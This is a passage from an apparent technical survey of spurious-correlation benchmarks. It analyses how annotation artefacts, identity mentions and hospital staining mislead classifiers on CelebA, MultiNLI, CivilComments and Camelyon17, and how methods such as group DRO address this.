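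Better annotation would not establish whether the people in the photographs would choose the same gender labels for themselves. The gender labels are among the most consistent in the dataset, but consistency only shows that outsiders read appearances in the same way.

Other researchers still use the dataset, usually without discussing the objection. Holstege and colleagues include it among three "commonly used" benchmarks. In their ethics statement, they warn of unintended effects on subgroups but do not mention the gender labels. One reason to keep CelebA is that classifiers that associate a label with demographic traits are a real problem, which Sagawa and colleagues chose the dataset to study, and measuring it requires some record of those traits. Another is that new results can be compared with many earlier ones.

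The paper that raised this objection also found that CelebA works well as a benchmark. It passed all three of the paper's validity tests: ERM fails on some groups, different methods get different scores, and CelebA agrees most with benchmarks of similar difficulty. The paper measured difficulty as how much better a model predicts the worst group's labels when trained with extra weight on small groups than when trained with ERM. On its logarithmic scale, CelebA scored 2.39, the highest of all the benchmarks, and Waterbirds scored 1.32. Gender is a much weaker cue than the Waterbirds background, so CelebA's high score probably also reflects the rarity of blond hair, which the extra weight corrects for as well.

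Their results suggest that another benchmark might replace CelebA for choosing a method. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, was the closest to CelebA in difficulty. The method that did best on CheXpert scored 87.4% on CelebA, where the highest score was 87.8%. This is only modest support, because several other methods also came within three points of the highest score.

Researchers could also keep the photographs and use different attribute columns, which the code from Sagawa and colleagues allows. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about hats on only 14 of 1,000 images and about eyeglasses on 3, so either would be a cleaner attribute than gender. Researchers would first have to find a label that correlates with either one strongly enough to mislead a network.

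## MultiNLI: sentence meaning against negation words

MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence is the *premise* and the second is the *hypothesis*. The annotation guidelines for SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, illustrate the three possible labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

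| Label | Given the premise, the hypothesis is | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | definitely true | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | possibly true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | definitely not true | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The intended feature is how the meanings of the two sentences relate. The spurious attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The correlation came from the way people wrote the hypotheses and, as with CelebA, the benchmark's makers did not add it deliberately.

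### How the hypotheses came to reveal their labels

For both datasets, crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that workers saved time by relying on a few habits. They wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a cause or a purpose, and often wrote contradictions by negating the premise. An entailed or neutral hypothesis rarely needs a negation word, so these words became associated with contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artefacts*.

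The SNLI guidelines probably encouraged some of these habits, since their example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. The example does not explain the negation words, because its contradiction has none. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) suggests that these words appear because negating a sentence is the easiest way to contradict it. In the data the paper examined, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction.

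Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found explicit negation in the contradictions of a medical dataset, even though physicians annotated it. Other contradictions in the dataset simply assert good health. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found artefacts in hypotheses generated by language models. Asking a person or a model to write a sentence for a given label seems to be enough to produce artefacts.

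### Predicting the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured the artefacts with a *hypothesis-only baseline*, a classifier given only the hypothesis and not the premise. They used fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by the words and short word sequences it contains. There is no inference to make without the premise, so any accuracy above guessing has to come from artefacts.

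| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

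Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into pairs that fastText got right ("easy") and pairs that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models that also saw the premise scored 87.6% on the easy MultiNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. This gap probably overstates how much the model relied on artefacts, since some easy pairs may be easy for legitimate reasons.

Training only on hard pairs would not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in entailments and neutral pairs, making it a cue for those labels instead.

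### The benchmark version and its six groups

With the official test set closed to them and only about 5% of the data in the public development set, Sagawa and colleagues combined the training and development sets, dropped pairs without an agreed label, and shuffled the rest into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. LaBonte and colleagues list the six groups:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
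|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, no negation word | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| Entailment, negation word | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 | 886 |
| Neutral, no negation word | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| Neutral, negation word | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 | 1,148 |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| Contradiction, negation word | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 | 6,655 |
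| **Total** | 206,175 | 100% | 82,462 | 123,712 |

The large test set makes scores on the rare groups much steadier than on CelebA, where the worst group has 180 photographs. But it leaves a training set about half the usual size, so average accuracy on this version is not comparable with results on the official split. Each premise came with three hypotheses, so shuffling individual pairs also puts many test premises into the training set with a different hypothesis.

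The attribute is crude because its list of four words omits "not". *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) identifies "not" as one of the top cues for contradiction in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues illustrate negation with an SNLI contradiction in which a woman is "not taking money" for her goods, but the benchmark's rule would classify it as "no negation word".

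### How little the cue helps

Negation words appear in 14,671 of the training hypotheses, or 7.1%. Of these, 76% are contradictions, 14% are neutral and 10% are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues rank words by *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

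If the four negation words are counted as one, the fraction is 0.054 / (0.071 × 0.333), or about 2.3, so a negation word and a contradiction occur together about 2.3 times as often as they would if they were independent.

That is a strong association, but it only matters when a negation word is present. The best rule based on the attribute alone predicts "contradiction" if the hypothesis has a negation word and "entailment", the most common of the remaining labels, if it does not. Its training accuracy is

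$$\frac{11{,}158+67{,}376}{206{,}175}=38.1\%$$

Always answering "entailment" gives 33.4% accuracy, so the cue adds less than five points. The hypothesis-only classifier beat guessing by 17 to 19 points on the official test sets, so most of its advantage must have come from other cues.

The three labels are equally common overall, but among hypotheses with a negation word, contradictions outnumber neutral examples by 5.6 to 1 and entailments by 7.3 to 1. Among hypotheses without one, contradictions are only about 14% less common than either of the other labels. A model that has learned these odds should therefore lean strongly toward "contradiction" when a hypothesis contains a word like "never", but only slightly away from it when there is no negation word.

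### BERT under ERM and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, for 20 passes through the data in the standard setting and three with early stopping.

| Setting | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
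| Early stopping | ERM | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

The standard results show the same pattern as CelebA. Both networks fit nearly every training pair, and group DRO makes almost no difference. With early stopping, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by about 12 points and lowers average accuracy by 1.4 points.

Early stopping sharply lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but hardly changed it on MultiNLI. A network that had learned only the negation rule would have misclassified every entailment and neutral pair with a negation word, whereas BERT got about two-thirds of its worst group right. The rule helps little on the 93% of pairs without a negation word, so BERT has to learn something else to classify them.

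An L2 penalty and equal sampling from each group both worked on the photographs but failed on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths of L2 penalty, and none improved BERT's worst-group accuracy. Drawing pairs from the six groups with equal probability gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO in the same search over settings. Equal sampling raises the share of training pairs that contain a negation word from 7% to half. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

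Later methods have not done better. In LaBonte and colleagues' comparison, class-balanced ERM scored 69.2%, their version of DFR scored 70.8% and group DRO scored 73.5%. DFR's lead over class-balanced ERM was only 1.6 points on MultiNLI, compared with 10.5 on Waterbirds and 19.8 on CelebA. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* found that MultiNLI fails a validity test for spurious-correlation benchmarks.

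### Which group fails

The introduction to Sagawa and colleagues' paper gives contradictions without a negation word as an example of a group on which a model would fail. That group makes up 28% of the training data, and the lopsided odds suggest that models should lose little accuracy on it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) identifies neutral pairs with a negation word as the worst group. This fits the odds better, and neutral sentences may also be easier than entailed ones to mistake for contradictions.

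Entailments with a negation word may also be the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.6 points for ERM's worst-group accuracy of 66.4%. The binomial formula gives 1.6 points for the 886 entailments with a negation word in the test set, but 1.4 for the 1,148 neutral pairs with one. Sagawa and colleagues may have found that entailments were their worst group, or they may have used the size of the smallest group in the formula. Comparisons of methods should report all six group accuracies, because the worst group can change from one method to another.

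Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model could avoid mistakes by not answering when its confidence was low. When BERT answered only the half of the pairs on which it was most confident, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst. Many of the errors on the worst group were therefore made with high confidence, so a confidence threshold does not catch them.

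### Whether negation is spurious at all

Removing "never" from a sentence often reverses its meaning, whereas removing the background from a Waterbirds photograph leaves the correct label unchanged. The hypothesis "Nobody was in the hall" is an entailment if the premise is "The hall was completely empty" and a contradiction if the premise is "The hall was full of people". To tell these cases apart properly, a classifier has to combine "nobody" with the premise rather than ignore it.

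The spurious part is therefore the direct link from a negation word to the label, regardless of the premise. Gururangan and colleagues similarly write that artefacts do not make any particular example incorrect. The fault is in the mix of examples, and they suggest balancing artefacts across the labels instead of eliminating them. A method that erased negation from a network's features, as some methods erase colour from Colored MNIST, would destroy information the task requires. Retraining the last layer may help so little because the useful and misleading effects of a negation word are hard to separate at that stage.

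Worst-group accuracy is still a fairly good measure here, because a model can make full use of negation and score highly. A low score is harder to interpret. Sentences with negation may be harder to reason about, in which case BERT would do worse on them even without a misleading correlation. Group DRO gains 12 points from the same training data, so difficulty alone does not explain the errors, but nobody knows what a model free of the bias would score.

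### Word overlap and HANS

A single attribute also misses cues that depend on both sentences. Crowdworkers often wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues saw similar trends in MultiNLI. A model can therefore learn to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share most of their words.

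McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS in 2019 to detect this. It contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates and targets three faulty rules, which *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) lists as lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. These invented pairs show how each rule goes wrong:

| Faulty rule: predict entailment if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
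|---|---|---|
| reuses words from the premise | The judge thanked the lawyer. | The lawyer thanked the judge. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The judge near the lawyer slept. | The lawyer slept. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the judge slept, the lawyer left. | The judge slept. |

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so researchers count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Guessing gives 50%.

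*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 84.6% on MultiNLI's matched evaluation set and 52.4% on HANS. On the HANS pairs where the words overlap but the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, it scored 9.5%. Grouping the data by negation words would not have revealed this failure, and group DRO with those groups would not directly target it.

The UNMASK method searches for shortcuts automatically, then trains the classifier alongside a second model that handles those shortcuts, so the classifier gains less from learning them. Accuracy on the same overlap pairs rose to 40.1% when the search covered only single words, and to 54.3% when it included cues spanning both sentences, such as the ratio of their lengths. The 54.3% figure varied by about 19 points between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

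RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, does better but still has the bias. When Reif and Schwartz (2023) trained it on all of MultiNLI in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, it was right on 99.8% of the HANS entailments and 56.5% of the non-entailments. They then grouped similar training pairs into clusters, removed those whose label was unusual for their cluster, and trained the network again on the remaining 79%. Its accuracy on HANS non-entailments fell to 2.9%, compared with 55.7% when the same number of pairs was removed at random. Almost all of the network's resistance to the overlap rule therefore came from the minority of pairs that broke the usual patterns.

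### Newer language models

Large language models can do this task from a written instruction, without training on MultiNLI's labels. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS this way. Their BERT models, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% and 52% and predicted "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS pairs. GPT-4o evidently relied much less on word overlap. However, the comparison changes both the model and the training method, so it does not show which of them helped.

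Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on sentences with whole classes of words removed. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{changed}}-c}{s_{\text{original}}-c}$$

Here, s is the model's accuracy on the changed or original sentences, and c is the accuracy of guessing. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 65% on a three-label task keeps 56% of its advantage over guessing.

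With every noun removed, the seven models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% on MultiNLI. They kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Memorisation could explain the difference if MultiNLI was in the models' pretraining data. But where Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check for a premise in public pretraining data, they found no evidence that the changes affected pairs less when their premises appeared there.

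They also wrote a test that no model could have memorised, using premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. When they instead removed the function words that carry such cues, the models kept more of their accuracy on the other pairs.

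Newer models can therefore still exploit the artefacts when little else is left of a sentence. This is weaker evidence about intact sentences, where the models can use the full meaning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the results are more informative about the benchmark than about the models. The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), though they tested it on only 400 pairs per task.

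## CivilComments: toxicity against mentions of identity groups

CivilComments contains comments that readers posted on news sites, and the task is to classify each one as toxic or not. The intended feature is the comment's meaning and tone. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group, such as Muslims or women, because comments that mention certain groups are toxic more often than other comments. As in MultiNLI, nobody added this correlation deliberately, and the misleading words are part of the text that the classifier has to understand.

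### How the comments got their labels

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released the data in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They define a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might drive people out of the discussion. Crowdworkers rated about 1.8 million comments for toxicity and, for about 450,000 of them, also answered questions such as which races or ethnicities the comment referred to. Crowdworkers can recognise mentions that a word search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage".

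Borkan and colleagues used a model to select some of the 450,000 comments so that raters would often see identity mentions. These mentions are therefore more common in the benchmark than on the news sites.

Koh and colleagues produced the benchmark version for WILDS. They divided the comments into 269,038 for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing, and kept all comments on the same article together. They turned the ratings for toxicity and for each identity into yes-or-no labels by majority vote. They also merged some of the original identities, which left eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. "Other religions" includes Jewish people, one of the groups on which Borkan and colleagues had found that existing classifiers performed worst, so the merged column can hide that problem.

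The identity labels record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so the benchmark cannot measure whether a classifier is unfair to, for example, comments written by Black people.

### Sixteen overlapping groups

Koh and colleagues pair each of the eight identities with each of the two labels, which gives 16 groups, such as toxic comments that mention women. They score a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. They split by label because a model could have the same accuracy on two identities while flagging many harmless comments that mention one and missing many toxic comments that mention the other.

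The 16 groups overlap and leave some comments out, unlike the four in Waterbirds, where every image belongs to exactly one. A non-toxic comment about Black women belongs to two groups, and a comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to none. In the test set, 52,547 comments mention at least one identity, and they account for 71,854 group memberships. The other 81,235 comments, 61% of the test set, do not affect the worst-group score.

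Overlap also complicates training, because standard group DRO requires each example to belong to one group. Koh and colleagues tried making a separate group for every combination of label and identities (2⁹ = 512 groups), but this worked no better than simpler groupings.

### How far a mention shifts the odds

The group sizes that Koh and colleagues list for the test set, together with its total of 15,224 toxic comments, give the share of toxic comments with and without each mention:

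| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Toxic, with the mention | Toxic, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4,872 | 31.5% | 10.6% |
| White | 7,969 | 28.2% | 10.3% |
| LGBTQ | 4,426 | 27.5% | 10.8% |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 23.3% | 10.7% |
| Male | 14,295 | 15.4% | 10.9% |
| Other religions | 3,500 | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| Female | 16,449 | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| Christian | 13,361 | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Any of the eight | 52,547 | 16.7% | 7.9% |

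The correlation between mentioning an identity and toxicity is strong for some identities, weak for others, and negative for Christians. For every identity, at most half of the comments that mention it are toxic, so the most accurate rule based on any one identity column is to label every comment non-toxic, which is correct for 88.7% of the training set. As with gender in CelebA, the identity mention is useful only in combination with other evidence.

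Suppose a comment's wording is four times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, whoever the comment mentions. The comment has a 26% chance of being toxic if it mentions none of the eight identities and a 65% chance if it mentions Black people. A classifier that has learned these odds will flag the comment that mentions Black people but not the one that mentions none of the identities.

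### Flagged harmless comments and missed abuse

Borkan and colleagues demonstrated the error in Perspective, Google's public toxicity classifier. For each identity g, they measured how often a harmless comment that mentions g gets a lower toxicity score s than a toxic comment from the rest of the data:

$$\text{BPSN AUC}_g=P\big(s(x^-)<s(x^+)\big),\qquad x^-\in D_g^-,\quad x^+\in D^+$$

Here D_g⁻ is the set of harmless comments that mention g, and D⁺ is the set of toxic comments that do not. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative". A perfect classifier scores 1, and random scores give 0.5. On simple sentences generated from templates, an early version of Perspective scored 0.43 for the word "homosexual", so more often than not it rated a harmless sentence with that word as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it.

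Perspective's developers then added harmless training comments containing such words, and the figure rose to 0.91. This is good evidence that imbalanced training data had caused much of the problem. The improvement on real comments was clear only for short ones, where the developers had concentrated the extra data.

In WILDS, ordinary training fails in a different way. Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with several methods:

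| Training method | Average | Worst of 16 groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% ± 3.6 |
| Equal sampling from the two classes | 89.8% | 69.2% ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO with the two classes as groups | 90.2% | 69.1% ± 1.8 |

ERM was less accurate on toxic comments than on harmless ones. For example, it correctly classified only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. Its low worst-group score therefore comes mainly from missed toxic comments, although the benchmark is meant to detect bias against harmless mentions. Toxic comments are rare, like blond people in CelebA, so missing them adds little to the average loss that ERM minimizes. Giving the two classes equal weight raised the worst-group score by 13 points without using any identity labels.

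The bias against harmless mentions is easier to see once the classes have equal weight. These are the accuracies of the group DRO model in the last row, with the identities in the same order as before:

| Identity mentioned | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 88.4% | 75.1% |
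| Other religions | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The more often comments that mention a group are toxic, the more of the harmless ones the model flagged, with one small exception. It flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. It missed 20% of the toxic comments that mention Black people and 31% of those that mention Christians.

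Giving the toxic and non-toxic classes equal weight makes identity mentions a stronger cue for toxicity. In the original training data, 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic. With equal weighting, that share rises to 61%, compared with 40% for comments without a mention, so "toxic" becomes the better guess based on an identity mention alone.

The results in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) fit this explanation. Discarding harmless comments until the classes were equal gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, below the 61.3% of their ERM model. Discarding comments until toxicity was equally common with and without a mention of an identity group gave 71.8%, even though it left less training data. Class balancing did better, at 67.5%, when they kept all the comments and sampled the classes equally.

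Correcting for one identity can also reduce accuracy on comments that mention another. When Koh and colleagues formed groups from the label and the "Black" column, accuracy improved slightly on comments that mention Black people but fell on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

The bias persists in recent work. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a model that correctly classified only 44.0% of harmless comments mentioning Black people and 60.1% of those mentioning Muslims, labeling the rest toxic. Both figures come from a single training run.

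The data contains other shortcuts besides identity mentions. *UNMASK* used an automatic search to find ten features that both BERT and RoBERTa exploited. Six contained words for the eight identities and a seventh concerned racism and sexism, but the other three were patterns not recorded in the identity columns. A model could rely on those three, and none of the 16 groups is designed to reveal it.

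### Four groups instead of sixteen

Many papers replace the eight columns with a single attribute, which records whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Every comment then belongs to exactly one of four groups. LaBonte and colleagues give their sizes:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 | 74,780 |
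| Harmless, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| Toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 | 8,769 |
| **Total** | 269,038 | 100% | 45,180 | 133,782 |

The smallest group consists of toxic comments that mention nobody, which the 16-group score ignores.

Scores on the four groups tend to be about ten points higher than scores on the 16 groups. Sampling equally from the two classes scored 69.2% on the 16 groups in WILDS and 78.9% on the four groups in LaBonte and colleagues' comparison. Group DRO scored 80.4% in the same comparison. Idrissi and colleagues also trained group DRO with the any-identity attribute but report 69.9%, presumably because they scored it on the 16 finer groups. The models and stopping rules also differ, so the choice of groups may not explain the whole gap.

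Part of the gap comes from averaging. Across all eight identities, the WILDS accuracies for non-toxic comments average about 86% when weighted by group size. The 72.2% accuracy for comments that mention Black people has little effect on that average because comments about men, women and Christians are far more numerous.

LaBonte and colleagues leave 16-group results out of their comparison for this reason, but other papers are less clear. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 79.5% for a method that needs no group labels. The method looks for training examples unusually far from the rest of their class, treats them as a minority group, and learns to remove the features that set them apart. The earlier methods in the paper's table score between 68.7% and 70.1%. A nine-point lead would be remarkable on the 16 groups, but 79.5% is an ordinary score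 on four. Li and colleagues list the eight identities but do not state how they formed the groups for scoring, so it is worth checking the released code before treating the result as a record.

The "any identity" column in the WILDS software does not exactly match the four-group attribute, because it covers all the original identities, including disabilities. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) assigns each comment to the first identity it mentions and uses a test set of 20,000 comments drawn from the full collection. Of these, 146 fall under "black", compared with 4,872 in WILDS. If about a third of the 146 are toxic, one comment changes the accuracy on the toxic ones by two points.

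### A reference model that always gave the same answer

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL, their method for inferring environments from a reference model's mistakes, on the WILDS version:

| Method | Identity labels used in training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 92.0% | 61.6% ± 1.3 |
| EIIL | No | 90.5% | 67.0% ± 2.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 89.0% | 69.8% ± 2.4 |

EIIL appears to recover most of the benefit of identity labels without using them, although according to the appendix, its reference model was a constant classifier, which gave every comment the same prediction.

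On this dataset, EIIL put the comments that the reference model classified correctly into one environment and its errors into another, then trained a new model on the two with group DRO. The reference model called every comment harmless, so one environment held all the harmless comments and the other held all the toxic ones. This made EIIL equivalent to group DRO over class labels, which had scored 69.1% in WILDS. EIIL's score of 67.0% is therefore not evidence that it can discover identity groups in text.

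Creager and colleagues tried several settings for the reference model and kept the one that led to the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. That selection used identity labels, as did the tuning of the other methods, so all three scores are optimistic.

This outcome makes sense because the cue is weak. EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature, but the most accurate rule based on identity mentions labels every comment non-toxic. That rule is wrong on every toxic comment, whether or not it mentions an identity, so its errors can't be used to separate comments by identity mention.

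For the group DRO baseline, Creager and colleagues divided comments into those with and without an identity mention, but did not split these two groups by label. It is not obvious why this method did as well as balancing the classes, since even training only on comments with a mention would have raised the toxic share from 11% to just 16%. Using more detailed combinations of the identities did not help significantly.

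### Whether a mention is spurious

Much real abuse targets people for their identity. "They should all be deported" may be a harsh remark about convicted smugglers or an attack on an ethnic group, so a classifier needs information about whom it refers to. Removing identity mentions would therefore discard useful information, as removing negation would in MultiNLI. Only the direct link from a mention to the toxicity label is spurious.

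The strength of the link between identity mentions and toxicity depends on how the data was collected. In the CivilComments test set, comments that mention Black people are 2.8 times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), another toxicity dataset, 75% of the examples about Black people are toxic, which is 1.6 times the average. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), the figure is 48%, or 1.2 times the average. A classifier that learned these rates from one dataset would be miscalibrated on the others.

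Relying on identity mentions to detect toxicity can also cause harm, even if the correlation between the two is stable. A site that removed harmless comments about gay people because other comments about them are abusive would make it harder to discuss their lives.

Koh and colleagues point to extra labels in the original data that might help separate the two uses of identity. Raters marked whether they saw a comment as an identity attack, a threat, an insult or obscene, among other types of toxicity. A model trained on the identity-attack label could learn when a mention is part of the abuse.

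### Disagreement between raters

The highest achievable worst-group score is unknown because the toxicity labels are uncertain. Sources differ on how many people rated each comment. Koh and colleagues report at least ten, while *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), which uses a subset of 448,000 comments, reports up to ten for most of them. In a larger set of 1.25 million comments from the same source, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) finds that 66% had only four raters.

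The number of raters matters most for borderline comments. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic. If a comment is labeled toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic, this one gets that label 35% of the time with four raters and 15% of the time with ten. A classifier that predicted the majority view of all possible raters would be marked wrong in those cases.

These labeling errors have a large effect on measured accuracy for the small toxic groups. The test set has 2,980 harmless comments that mention other religions and 520 toxic ones. If 2% of the harmless comments had been mislabeled as toxic by chance, they would account for about 60 of the 520, or more than a tenth. A classifier that correctly judged those 60 to be harmless would be marked wrong on them, so it could not reach 90% accuracy on the toxic group.

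Raters may also disagree more about some identities than others, which would make equal accuracy an unrealistic target. One check would be to train a model only on comments about one identity and measure its accuracy on such comments. Koh and colleagues had too few comments per identity to do this. For example, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data.

More raters would reduce the role of chance, but the majority view would still depend on who the raters were. *ModelCitizens* therefore collects separate judgements from members of the group that a post targets and from non-members. The CivilComments benchmark combines all ratings into one label, so a classifier that agreed with the targeted group against the majority would lose points.

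## Camelyon17: tumour tissue against hospital

The task in Camelyon17 is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, in images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Koh and colleagues built the benchmark version for WILDS from 50 digitised microscope slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The intended feature is the shape and arrangement of the cells. The spurious feature is any aspect of a slide's colour and texture that is associated with tumour at some hospitals but not at others. It is harder to name than the spurious features in the other six datasets because no column records it.

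A slide can take up several gigabytes, so Koh and colleagues cut each one into overlapping patches of 96 × 96 pixels, about a tenth of a millimetre across. A patch counts as tumour if pathologists marked at least one pixel of tumour in its central 32 × 32 square. It counts as normal if that square has no tumour and at least 20% normal tissue, even if there is tumour elsewhere in the patch.

The original Camelyon17 challenge had slides from all five hospitals in both its training and test data. The WILDS version separates the hospitals:

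| Set | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Out-of-distribution validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |
| **Total** | Five | 50 | 455,954 |

Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test set because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the benchmark is harder than if they had picked a hospital at random.

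Some later papers give different counts. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) lists 302,000, 34,000 and 85,000 patches, which add up to well below the total it also reports. It omits one of the validation sets, and its figure for the fourth hospital is closer to the size of the in-distribution validation set. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reproduced all four official sizes from a public copy of the data, using the hospital number attached to each patch. According to *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026), hospitals 0, 3 and 4 in that numbering are used for training, and hospitals 1 and 2 only for evaluation.

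### Why the hospital does not predict the label

Koh and colleagues kept nearly all the tumour patches, then drew normal patches at random until the two classes were equally common within each hospital and each set. A rule that predicts the label from the hospital alone would therefore be right 50% of the time in training, the same as guessing, whereas the background rule in Waterbirds is right 95% of the time.

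Colour can still mislead a network. Laboratories stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A healthy lymph node looks deep purple because it is packed with small cells that are mostly nucleus. Tumour cells are larger and often look paler.

Suppose normal patches at the training hospitals score about 60 on an invented scale of purpleness, and tumour patches about 40. A network could call everything below 50 a tumour and nearly always be right. If another hospital's staining adds 25 points to every patch, its normal patches score about 85 and its tumour patches about 65. The rule misses every tumour there, and accuracy drops to 50%. Purpleness still separates the classes just as well at the new hospital, but the threshold should be 75.

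With y for the label (1 for tumour), d for the hospital and c for the colour, the situation is

$$P(y=1\mid d)=\tfrac12\ \text{ for every } d,\qquad\text{but}\qquad P(y=1\mid c,d)\ \text{ depends on } d$$

The hospital a patch came from does not help predict tumour by itself, but it can help when combined with colour. If the training hospitals stain differently, the best colour threshold differs between them, and a network that recognises each hospital's style can apply the right one. Such a network would classify more patches from those hospitals correctly but would have no suitable threshold for a new hospital.

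A slide's particular shade could also predict the label to some extent, because Koh and colleagues balanced the classes within each hospital but not within each slide, and slides with large tumours contribute more tumour patches. The metadata lists the slide for each patch, so this would be simple to measure.

### What happens when the hospital does predict the label

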